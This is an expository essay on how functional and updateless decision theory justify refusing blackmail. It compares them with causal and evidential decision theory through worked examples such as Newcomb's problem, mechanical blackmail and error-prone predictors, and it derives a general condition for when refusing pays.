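# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory Arguments for Refusing Blackmail

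## The choice a blackmailed person faces

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are recent accounts of rational choice in which an agent chooses the general way of responding that does best, counting its effect on anyone who foresees it. Supporters conclude that a rational agent will often refuse blackmail, even when the punishment for refusing would be worse than paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, who introduced FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), count resistance to extortion among its advantages. The older view among decision theorists is that a rational victim pays, which makes rational people attractive victims.

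### A demand, a harm and a cost to the threatener

In blackmail, a threatener demands something from a target and threatens harm if the target refuses. The target must comply or refuse. Let D, the demand, be everything the target loses by complying, and let H, the harm, be everything the target loses if the threatener carries out the threat. H is larger than D; if it were smaller, the target would refuse. Carrying out the threat usually makes the threatener lose something too, because it takes money or effort, or exposes the threatener.

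The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple numerical example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Here D is $1,000 and H is $10,000. There are four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
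| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Alice presses the button, the result is an executed threat, meaning one that the threatener carries out because the target refused. This is the worst outcome for both of them. The harm can take forms other than destroyed cash. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. If he stays, she may spend the $100 and achieve nothing except harming him.

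In ordinary life, D is larger than the sum demanded. A target who pays may attract more threateners, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers as one explanation of the strong and common intuition that people should never give in. The threatener's reputation matters too, since following through makes the next threat easier to believe. If paying costs more than refusing once future effects are counted, everyone agrees that the target should refuse. Philosophers therefore argue about a single threat that nobody else learns of and that leads to no further threats, where paying costs less than refusing.

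The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmailing him. If he pays her hush money, the secret stays safe. If he refuses and exposes her, everyone learns what he did and that she is a blackmailer. Both of them would suffer, and Donald would be worse off than if he had paid.

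Once Donald has received the threat, he compares losing the money with losing his good name, finds the money the smaller loss, and pays. Stormy can make the same comparison before she decides whether to blackmail him. She goes ahead because she can predict that he will pay. If Donald were someone who would expose her whatever the damage to himself, and Stormy knew that, she would have nothing to gain and her own good name to lose, so she would leave him alone.

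### Why a threat has to be credible

Stormy reasons backward from the possible outcomes, a method game theorists call backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that a player using this method works through the responses and counter-responses that would follow each of her possible moves, picks the final result she likes best, and makes the move that leads to it.

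The procedure starts with the last move, which is Alice's. If Bob has refused, she can press the button and end up with $9,500 or leave it alone and keep $10,000. If she cares only about money, she leaves it alone. Bob can foresee this, so he has no reason to believe her threat, and he refuses even though the harm would be ten times the demand. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him.

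A credible threat is one that the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that credibility is hard to achieve because a threat burdens its maker when it fails, unlike a promise, which does so when it succeeds. Once Alice's threat has failed, pressing the button only adds to her losses. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, identified credibility as the threatener's main problem and listed four ways around it. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit that they lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do in the threatener's place, or be irrational or appear to be.

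Binding oneself is the odd one because it means gaining from having fewer options. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous, and according to the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), Reinhard Selten later gave it a formal treatment. Suppose that Alice connects her button to a device that will press it at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, and that Bob can see that she cannot disconnect it. Alice has no decision left to make. Bob now chooses between losing $1,000 and losing everything, so he pays. Alice can foresee this, so she gains by setting up the device. But Bob has to know about it. Slantchev illustrates this with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which deters nobody because the Soviets have not told the Americans that it exists. The device also has to work as intended. If Bob refuses anyway, out of stubbornness or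 because he misread the note, Alice cannot stop the device from ruining him and costing her $500.

In Schwarz's version of the case, Stormy needs no commitment device to make her threat credible, because Donald's refusal itself brings on the scandal and leaves her no later chance to relent. When a threat is an obvious bluff, ordinary backward induction already favours refusing it. FDT and UDT make a difference when the threat is credible and the target, considering only future consequences, would do better to pay.

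### The advantage of seeming irrational

Ellsberg treated irrationality as a tool for threateners, but targets can use it too. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes a robber who tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but opening the safe is also dangerous because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, and under its influence he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber, who saw him take the drug, realizes that threats will no longer work on him and flees.

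Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational and that burning the manuscripts was not. This is a careful version of the traditional conclusion about blackmail. A person can benefit from being irrational, or from being thought irrational, and a rational person might even arrange to become irrational, but what they then do is still irrational. Parfit was arguing against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that if a disposition is good for its owner, acting on it is also rational. FDT's defenders are much closer to Gauthier, because they think the choice that the traditional view calls irrational is rational.

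If the benefit comes entirely from reputation, Donald does best to look like a man who would expose Stormy and then quietly pay if she blackmails him. When a reader made a similar point, Schwarz agreed that being thought irrational is what helps, but added that there is also a sense in which people in such cases would do better if they really were irrational and always had been. How far a target can seem irrational without being so depends on how well the threatener can see through him. Parfit's robber is hard to fool because he sees his target take the drug.

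Whether refusing is irrational also depends on what Donald wants. Schwarz points out that a proud enough Donald would rather they both suffer than give in to Stormy. Refusing is then rational by the most ordinary standard, and Stormy has just as much reason not to blackmail him. The hard case is a Donald who has no such pride and wants only to lose as little as possible.

### Good outcomes, good news and predictors

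Two theories dominate the older debate about what such a person should do. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the contrast as one between bringing about good outcomes and receiving good news. The two theories usually agree. Studying for an exam, for example, raises a student's chance of passing and is also good news about the result. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. A smoker who believes this will think that quitting cannot lower her risk, so under CDT she may as well carry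 on if she enjoys it. Under EDT, at least on a simple reading, she should stop, because smoking would be bad news about her genes. Defenders of EDT reply that real cases hardly ever have this structure.

A predictor is someone who acts on a forecast of what an agent will do. Stormy is one, in a modest way, because she forecasts that Donald will pay and acts on the forecast before he has done anything. Philosophers have imagined far better predictors, such as the being from another planet with no known mistakes that Nozick (1969) suggested in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds to doubts that real people ever face anything similar with a detailed analysis of how a predictor could reach significant accuracy.

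In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An agent who follows EDT takes one box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. An agent who follows CDT takes both, because the million is already there or not, and taking both adds $1,000 either way. People who take one box usually get $1,000,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT respond that the problem rewards irrationality. This is also the traditional response to a Donald who deters blackmailers.

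Donald's position differs from Newcomb's problem in one respect. He knows what the predictor did, because he has received the threat, while the agent facing the opaque box does not. His case is more like a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Schwarz notes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that even EDT favours taking both boxes in that variant. An agent who can already see the money learns nothing further about it from its own choice.

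### Policies and precommitments

Stormy wants to know what Donald would do if she threatened him. That depends on his policy, the rule that fixes in advance what an agent does for each thing it might observe. "If anyone blackmails me, I pay" and "If anyone blackmails me, I expose them" are both policies. Game theorists use "strategy" in much the same way, for a set of instructions covering every point at which a player might have to choose. A policy can matter even if the occasion for it never comes up. Two men with these opposite policies behave the same as long as nobody threatens them, but a blackmailer who knows their policies will treat them differently.

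An agent who expects a threat can precommit, which means taking a step now that binds its later choice. Alice did this as a threatener, and targets can do it too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the United States' public policy of never paying ransom to terrorists. Having announced the policy, the government would lose credibility by paying, which gives it one more reason not to. Defenders of CDT accept all this. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a follower of CDT would eagerly bind herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the commitment took effect before the prediction, because it would then cause the predictor to fill the box. Schwarz agrees that binding oneself at that stage is uncontroversially right, and he holds that the bound agent makes no decision when the time comes and only carries out the earlier plan.

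Donald has not precommitted to refusing blackmail. He signed no pledge, took no drug and told nobody how he would respond, and he is now free to accept or refuse Stormy's demand. Schwarz thinks that Donald can no longer escape the threat, so the fact that refusers receive fewer threats has no bearing on what he should do. Supporters of FDT and UDT think that even now, without a precommitment, he should consider how his policy affects whether Stormy makes the threat at all.

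## How functional and updateless decision theory choose

The advice to Donald combines choosing between policies, instead of between single acts, with a way of working out what else would be different if he decided differently. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call these policy selection and logical counterfactuals, and present UDT as their combination. With only one of them, Donald would still pay some blackmailers.

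### Choosing a policy before looking

People usually find out what has happened and then pick the best act for that situation. An agent that uses policy selection instead ranks policies using the beliefs it had before it observed anything, picks the best one, and does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. If Donald works this way, he compares "pay if blackmailed" with "expose if blackmailed" as though Stormy had not yet written to him. He then uses her letter only to determine which part of his policy applies.

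Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that trades shares and receives a threat from someone who has read its code. Its designer would want it to refuse, because the blackmailer would see this in the code and leave it alone. A program that follows CDT would also build a program that refuses, but it pays when it receives a threat itself.

Proponents also give a general argument for choosing between policies. One possible policy is to respond to every observation with whatever act is best given that observation, which is what an ordinary agent does. An agent that chooses between policies therefore has every option an ordinary agent has, and more, so it cannot expect to do worse. This holds only when the agent judges from the starting point, averaging over everything that might happen. The policy with the best average can still prescribe a loss in the situation the agent ends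 up in.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, shows such a loss in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), using a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing always leaves it with $100. Once the coin has landed heads, paying will gain the agent nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT keep their money, although they would have agreed to pay if the predictor had asked them early enough. An agent that follows UDT pays. A target who refuses blackmail accepts a loss in the same way, because refusing is the better policy across all the situations he might have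 faced.

The theory is called updateless because the agent does not update its probabilities on its observations before ranking policies. It can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white, and the agent has to state the probability that each will be red. The best policy is to give the share of red balls among those still in the urn, and an agent that updates would give the same answer. The two methods usually agree, but they differ when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens in situations where it observes something else.

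Policy selection can also favour making threats. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a woman who threatens to hunt down and beat up a man if he steals from her. He steals something small, and going after him would leave her worse off than letting it go, so by backward induction she should let it go. Under UDT she may have reason to go after him if people rarely steal from someone known to follow through. The reasoning that makes a target harder to blackmail can therefore also make a threatener easier to believe.

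Policy selection leaves open which effects of a policy count. Soares and Fallenstein find that an agent that counts only what its policy causes will refuse a blackmailer who has yet to read its code, because its choice of policy can still cause him to expect a refusal. But it will pay a blackmailer who works from an old copy of the code, because nothing it does now can change that copy. To refuse both, it needs the second idea, which is to count what its policy logically determines as well as what it causes.

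### Two calculators

Soares and Fallenstein explain the second idea with a game in which two identical programs, in separate rooms, each cooperate or defect. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A program that follows CDT treats the other's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating scores 2p on average and defecting scores 2p + 1, so the program defects whatever p is. The other program does the same, so each scores 1.

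This calculation includes outcomes in which the two programs choose differently, which identical programs in identical positions cannot do. Without those outcomes, cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better. This comparison uses a logical counterfactual, in which the agent supposes that its decision procedure has a different output and changes the result everywhere anyone runs or models that procedure.

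Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation between systems that behave alike because they compute the same function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but if both work they will both show 7336, so anyone who sees one result can be fairly sure of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this relation to a person's decision and the forecast of a predictor who has an accurate model of that person's reasoning, whether the model is in the predictor's head, in notes on paper or in a computer simulation.

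Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the display causally and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. Things that match only by coincidence do not depend on each other subjunctively. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

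The dependence can be imperfect. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one of the calculators, and a predictor might misjudge someone. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent that copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the scores above, cooperating against it earns 1.6 on average and defecting earns 1.4. Cooperating scores higher whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

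Under FDT, as under EDT, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT differs from EDT in the case of a smoker who believes that one gene causes both her habit and cancer. Under FDT she may as well keep smoking, as under CDT. The predictor models how the agent decides and the gene does not, so supposing a different decision changes the prediction but not the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a follower of CDT treats the two cases differently, since she would gladly commit in advance to taking one box but would see no use in committing not to smoke.

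Much of the argument about blackmail depends on whether a real threatener's forecast is more like the second calculator's display or its colour.

### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares describe EDT, CDT and FDT as three versions of one instruction. For each available act, the agent imagines how the world would be if it chose that act and works out the average value of the result. It then picks the act with the highest average. The theories differ only in how the agent should imagine the world.

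```
EDT(P, x)    = argmax over a in A of  E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of  E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of  E( V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a) )
```

The symbols mean the following.

- A is the set of available acts, and a is one of them. "Argmax" means the act for which the expression after it is highest.
- V is the value of the outcome to the agent. E( V | … ) is the average of V, weighted by probability, on the supposition written after the bar.
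- P is the agent's probabilities.
- OBS is what the agent observes and x is the particular observation it has made. ACT is the agent's physical act.
- G is a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. Under CDT all the arrows are causal. Under FDT some of them show subjunctive dependence.
- The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value, changes everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone.
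- The underlined expression in the third formula is the name of a variable inside the agent's own model. It stands for whatever the agent's procedure will output, which the agent does not yet know.

A choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill shows what "do" adds. If a sensible person takes the $1, she probably has a good reason, such as a man nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Under EDT, taking the $1 is evidence that such a reason exists. Under CDT and FDT, she holds her surroundings fixed and works out that taking the $1 would leave her with $99 less than taking the $100.

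Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and let p be the probability that a follower of CDT assigns to the opaque box being full. The formulas then give these average winnings.

| Theory | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Under CDT the agent sets ACT, and no arrow leads from ACT to the box, so p is the same in both columns. Under FDT the agent sets the output of its procedure. Arrows lead from that output to both the act and the prediction, so the probability that the box is full changes from 99% to 1%. Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize the difference in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The EDT figures are the same as FDT's because here the act is also good evidence about the prediction.

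FDT also differs from CDT in how the agent uses what it has observed. The CDT formula conditions on OBS = x, so the agent considers only worlds in which it has made that observation. The FDT formula doesn't condition on x, and uses it only in the name of the variable, to identify which output the agent is choosing. An agent that has received a threat sets the variable for "my output on receiving a threat", and the arrows then determine how likely a threat is in the first place.

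In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent following CDT or EDT who sees both full takes that as given, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes. An agent following FDT sets its output for the observation "full", and the probability of seeing both boxes full depends on that output.

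If the output is to take one box, the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and the agent gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time, the agent finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000, so it averages $990,010. If the output is to take both, the agent finds the second box full only the 1% of the time that the predictor is wrong, and gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it gets $1,000, so it averages $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the second box, although it can see that it could also take the $1,000 in the other.

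Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such an agent must believe it can change the past. The agent knows that the box is full and that no signal travels back from its decision to the prediction. The past changes only in the imagined worlds it compares when it decides. They add that if physics already settles what a follower of CDT will do, then all but one of the acts she compares are also impossible, and she considers them anyway because doing so helps her choose. But the agent that follows FDT must suppose something harder, that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Nobody has a general method for drawing the arrows that are not causal, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct diagram.

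### From timeless to updateless to functional

Both ideas are older than FDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which favoured choosing between whole policies, and they note that Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. They say that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn discovered the second idea independently. Spohn presented his version as a form of CDT in a 2012 article subtitled *Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box*. Soares and Levinstein call it a very non-standard version of CDT.

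Yudkowsky called his theory timeless decision theory (TDT). People on LessWrong were discussing it by 2009, before he had published it, and Dai wrote his own proposal because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name UDT. Yudkowsky responded that month with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in which he advised agents to choose as though they controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky (2010), *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the full account. It adds correlated computations to the diagrams used in CDT and represents the person deciding as one of them. A TDT agent still chooses an act based on what it now knows, so TDT has the second idea without the first.

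Dai's updateless decision theory describes the agent as a program, S, that takes an input X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S inside it. Choosing Y settles what happens wherever the world runs S on X, and also wherever it runs another program that always gives the same answers as S, such as a good predictor. The agent works out what would follow from each possible Y and returns the one with the best consequences.

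*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a compact formula for updateless decision theory. For each output Y, the agent adds up M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over every possible history E of the world. U(E) is the value of that history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent returned Y on receiving X. The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" module, and he leaves open how it would work.

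This first version, now called UDT1, compares outputs for one input at a time, and Dai found a fault in it. In an example on LessWrong, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets the agent ask for $10 or $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks there is a 70% chance that it would have asked for $10 on tails, whatever it asks for now. Asking for $10 is then worth $7 on average and asking for $20 is worth $6, so it asks for $10. If it reasons the same way on tails, it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

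Dai corrected this in February 2010 with a version called UDT1.1. For each complete policy f, which assigns an output to every input, the agent adds up M(f, E) × U(E). It then follows the policy with the highest total. In the coin example there are four policies. Asking for $20 either way earns $20, asking for $10 either way earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing.

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2017), which announced Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, explains that the name "functional" comes from viewing an agent as carrying out a fixed function from its goals and past observations to its acts. The FDT formula above ranks acts, as UDT1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version that ranks policies, as UDT1.1 does, but use the simpler one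 because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

Dai and the defenders of FDT still disagree about how an agent should imagine a different output. In FDT, the agent applies the "do" operator to a diagram. According to an explanation by Soares quoted on LessWrong, Dai hopes for something closer to EDT, in which the agent asks how likely each outcome is given that "my program returns Y". Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT along these lines, but nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false statement of logic.

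Soares and Fallenstein describe a third method, which avoids probabilities. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a mathematical proof that some policy would lead to that outcome, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In the game between identical programs, the agent finds no proof that any policy would score 3, then finds a proof that cooperating would score 2, so it cooperates. The method is a definition more than a usable program, since no computer can always tell whether a proof exists. It also needs certainty about outcomes, so it does not cover a threatener who sometimes predicts wrongly.

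In a simple blackmail case, ranking acts and ranking policies lead to the same choice. The target has a decision to make only if a threat arrives, so its policy is just whether it would then pay or refuse. It compares how it would fare, on average, under each policy.

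## Mechanical blackmail and the condition for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison in a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends him a letter, so he knows what is happening. Here D is $1,000 and H is $1,000,000.

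The blackmailer wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter. She is a perfect predictor. The target now has the letter and must decide whether to send the $1,000.

The program does the same job as the device that Alice could attach to her button. Nobody has to decide to carry out the threat, so the target cannot hope that the blackmailer will relent. The blackmailer stands to lose as much as the target if he refuses, which gives her a strong reason not to blackmail people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to measure how much an outcome matters to the agent, so the $1,000 already includes any side effects of paying.

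An earlier version of the case is counterfactual blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. The target is a wealthy artificial agent that trades shares, and the blackmailer is an AI researcher who has acquired its code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. After its release the virus stays inactive for a day, and the only way to prevent the crash is for the agent to send $100 million within that time. The researcher releases it only on becoming quite sure that the agent will pay. (In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher works from the agent's original code, and the agent can modify itself before the threat arrives.)

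The demand is a thousandth of the harm in mechanical blackmail and two thirds of it in counterfactual blackmail. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, this ratio doesn't affect whether the agent should refuse, but it matters a lot if she can make mistakes.

### With the letter in hand

A target who follows CDT takes the running program as given. He will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, so he pays.

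A target who follows EDT also pays. He already knows from the letter that the program is running, so he would take his own refusal only as evidence that the information was about to come out.

A perfect predictor also causes a technical problem for EDT. Receiving the letter and then refusing has a probability of zero, so the value of refusing is undefined in EDT's formula. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT excludes acts with a probability of zero, which leaves only paying.

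The blackmailer can work through the same reasoning, so she knows that she can safely threaten followers of either theory.

A target who follows FDT considers each output his decision procedure could give on receiving a letter, and works out what else would be different if it gave that output.

- If the output is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program. The letter arrives, he sends the money, and he loses $1,000.
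- If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts this and does not run the program. No letter arrives, and he loses nothing.

He prefers to lose nothing, so he refuses. The three theories value the two acts as follows.

| Theory | Paying | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | –$1,000 | –$1,000,000 | Pay |
| EDT | –$1,000 | –$1,000,000, or no value if the predictor is perfect | Pay |
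| FDT | –$1,000 | $0 | Refuse |

A follower of CDT who considers refusing to pay imagines himself refusing with the letter in his hand, which means imagining that a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is stranger than basing the choice on a world in which nobody sent the letter, even though that may seem perverse to someone holding it.

Before releasing the virus, the researcher has to predict what the agent would do if it saw that the virus was out. Soares and Fallenstein suggest, as another explanation, that the agent acts as though it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of that prediction. If it is part of the prediction, refusing will keep the virus from being released. An agent that planned to refuse in the prediction and pay in reality would need some way to tell them apart, and a perfect predictor would have foreseen that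 too.

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objected to their presenting this calculation as a comparison of what would happen if the agent acted in different ways. The value they give to refusing comes entirely from a world in which the target gets no letter and so never refuses anything. Schwarz pointed out that if the target were to refuse, then trivially he would refuse, so that world cannot be the one that would result from his act. Schwarz recommended that they instead ask what would be the case if FDT gave a different answer to the problem.

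Their formula already works this way, since the agent changes the output of its procedure and not its physical act. Schwarz's point therefore doesn't change the arithmetic, but it shows that the $0 in the table is the value of being someone who would refuse, and that a person who refuses a program that is already running gets a much worse outcome.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

A perfect predictor never sends a blackmail letter to someone who would refuse it, so nobody ever has to carry out the refusal that FDT recommends. In Schwarz's version of the case, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT can still receive a threat.

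Yudkowsky and Soares consider this possibility too. They suppose that the blackmailer has a probability of 0.0009 of wrongly predicting that a target will pay. This is the false alarm rate, e. A target whose policy is to pay always receives the letter and always loses $1,000. A target whose policy is to refuse receives it 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, so his average loss is

```
0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900
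```

A follower of FDT therefore refuses. If he receives a letter, he knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him, but he still refuses and loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this loss as a consequence of the policy that does better on average. They add that he would not want to switch to CDT after receiving a letter. If he were disposed to switch, he would pay, and blackmailers would threaten him more often.

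They then write that he should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%, which does not fit their own arithmetic. At that rate refusing costs $110 on average, while paying costs $1,000. They have also just advised refusing at 0.09%, and refusing cannot become a worse policy when the blackmailer is more accurate. The two policies cost the same when e is 0.1%, so Yudkowsky and Soares probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

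A comment under the LessWrong post *Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse* gives the right threshold. The commenter writes that, with these stakes, a follower of FDT might pay if the blackmailer had a 0.1% chance of guessing wrongly, or if the follower was less than 99.9% confident that the blackmailer was a perfect predictor.

The commenter also contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent should take one box even if the predictor is right only 55% of the time. With $1,000 in one box and possibly $1,000,000 in the other, the break-even point is 50.05%. A weak predictor is good enough there because the agent gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. Mechanical blackmail involves the same sums, but refusing risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so an agent should refuse only if the predictor is almost never wrong. The commenter concludes that the blackmail case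 is less relevant to real life, where people may meet a predictor who is right 55% or 90% of the time but never a perfect one.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the blackmailer sometimes threatens a refuser but never overlooks someone who would have paid. A real blackmailer who acted only when she was quite sure would probably overlook many such people. Suppose she overlooks half of them and still has a false alarm rate of 0.0009. Paying is now the better policy, because it costs $500 on average, since half the time no letter comes, while refusing still costs $900. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their method. The better policy depends on how much more often payers receive threats than refusers do, and a cautious blackmailer threatens both less often.

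### The general condition

Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Soares and Fallenstein state a general rule for when to refuse, but one follows from these calculations. A target whose policy is to refuse loses H whenever he receives a threat. A target whose policy is to pay loses D whenever he receives one. Each policy therefore has an average cost equal to the chance of a threat under that policy multiplied by the loss that follows. Refusing is better if and only if

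```
P(threat, given a refusing policy) × H  <  P(threat, given a paying policy) × D
```

Dividing both sides by H and by the chance that a payer receives a threat shows that the target should refuse if refusers receive threats less than D/H times as often as payers do. That means fewer than one threat for every thousand that payers receive in mechanical blackmail, and fewer than two for every three in counterfactual blackmail.

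The rule assumes that the threatener always carries out the threat against a refuser and that paying always prevents the harm. Both are true in mechanical blackmail because of how the program works. If a threatener might relent, H should be multiplied by the chance that she carries out the threat. If she might take the money and do the harm anyway, the expected cost of paying rises.

The result does not depend on how common blackmail is. If only one potential blackmailer in ten is willing to try it, payers and refusers both receive a tenth as many threats, so the comparison between them stays the same.

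The size of the demand matters, and a blackmailer can choose it. Suppose that in mechanical blackmail she has a false alarm rate of 0.0009 and asks for $899 instead of $1,000. Refusing still costs $900 on average, so a follower of FDT now does better to pay. In general, she can extract any sum smaller than the false alarm rate times the harm (e × H). A perfect predictor can extract nothing from the same target, so, oddly, a blackmailer gains by being known to make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not draw this conclusion, although it follows from their calculation.

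The target may also have policies between always paying and always refusing. The LessWrong commenter suggests refusing just often enough that the blackmailer makes no money on average. In mechanical blackmail this need not be often, since the blackmailer gains $1,000 from a payment and loses $1,000,000 from a refusal. If the target refuses one letter in a thousand, each threat brings her an average of

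```
0.999 × $1,000 – 0.001 × $1,000,000 = –$1
```

so she does better to leave him alone. If somebody threatens him anyway, his average loss is $1,999, compared with $1,000,000 under a policy of always refusing.

This policy works only against a blackmailer who can estimate how likely the target is to refuse but cannot foresee what he will do on a given occasion. If he decides by rolling dice and she can predict the roll, she will run the program the 999 times in a thousand that he will pay. The policy also assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer, who wants to be quite sure of payment, might be put off by an even smaller chance of refusal, or she might ignore a chance of one in a thousand.

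The probabilities in the condition are those the target would have given before any letter came. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes this easier to accept by assigning the calculation to the target's earlier self. In its example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing fact about someone unless the victim pays $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat and would not have made it without predicting that the victim would pay. Since everyone agrees that the victim should have precommitted to refusing, the essay proposes making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

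A person making that commitment does not yet know whether the predictor will wrongly threaten him, so he weighs the cost of paying against a small chance of suffering the full harm. If publishing the fact would cost him $10,000, he should commit to refusing as long as the predictor wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a hundred.

### Threateners who do not look

Against a good enough predictor, the condition favours refusing almost any demand. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* retells the problem as a ransomware attack, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data and the company must pay $100 or lose it. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted the attack and faces bad publicity and police attention, so the extortionist first predicts whether the company will pay. The prediction is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. When that happens, a company that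 follows FDT refuses and loses its data, and the essay accepts this loss because the policy works the rest of the time.

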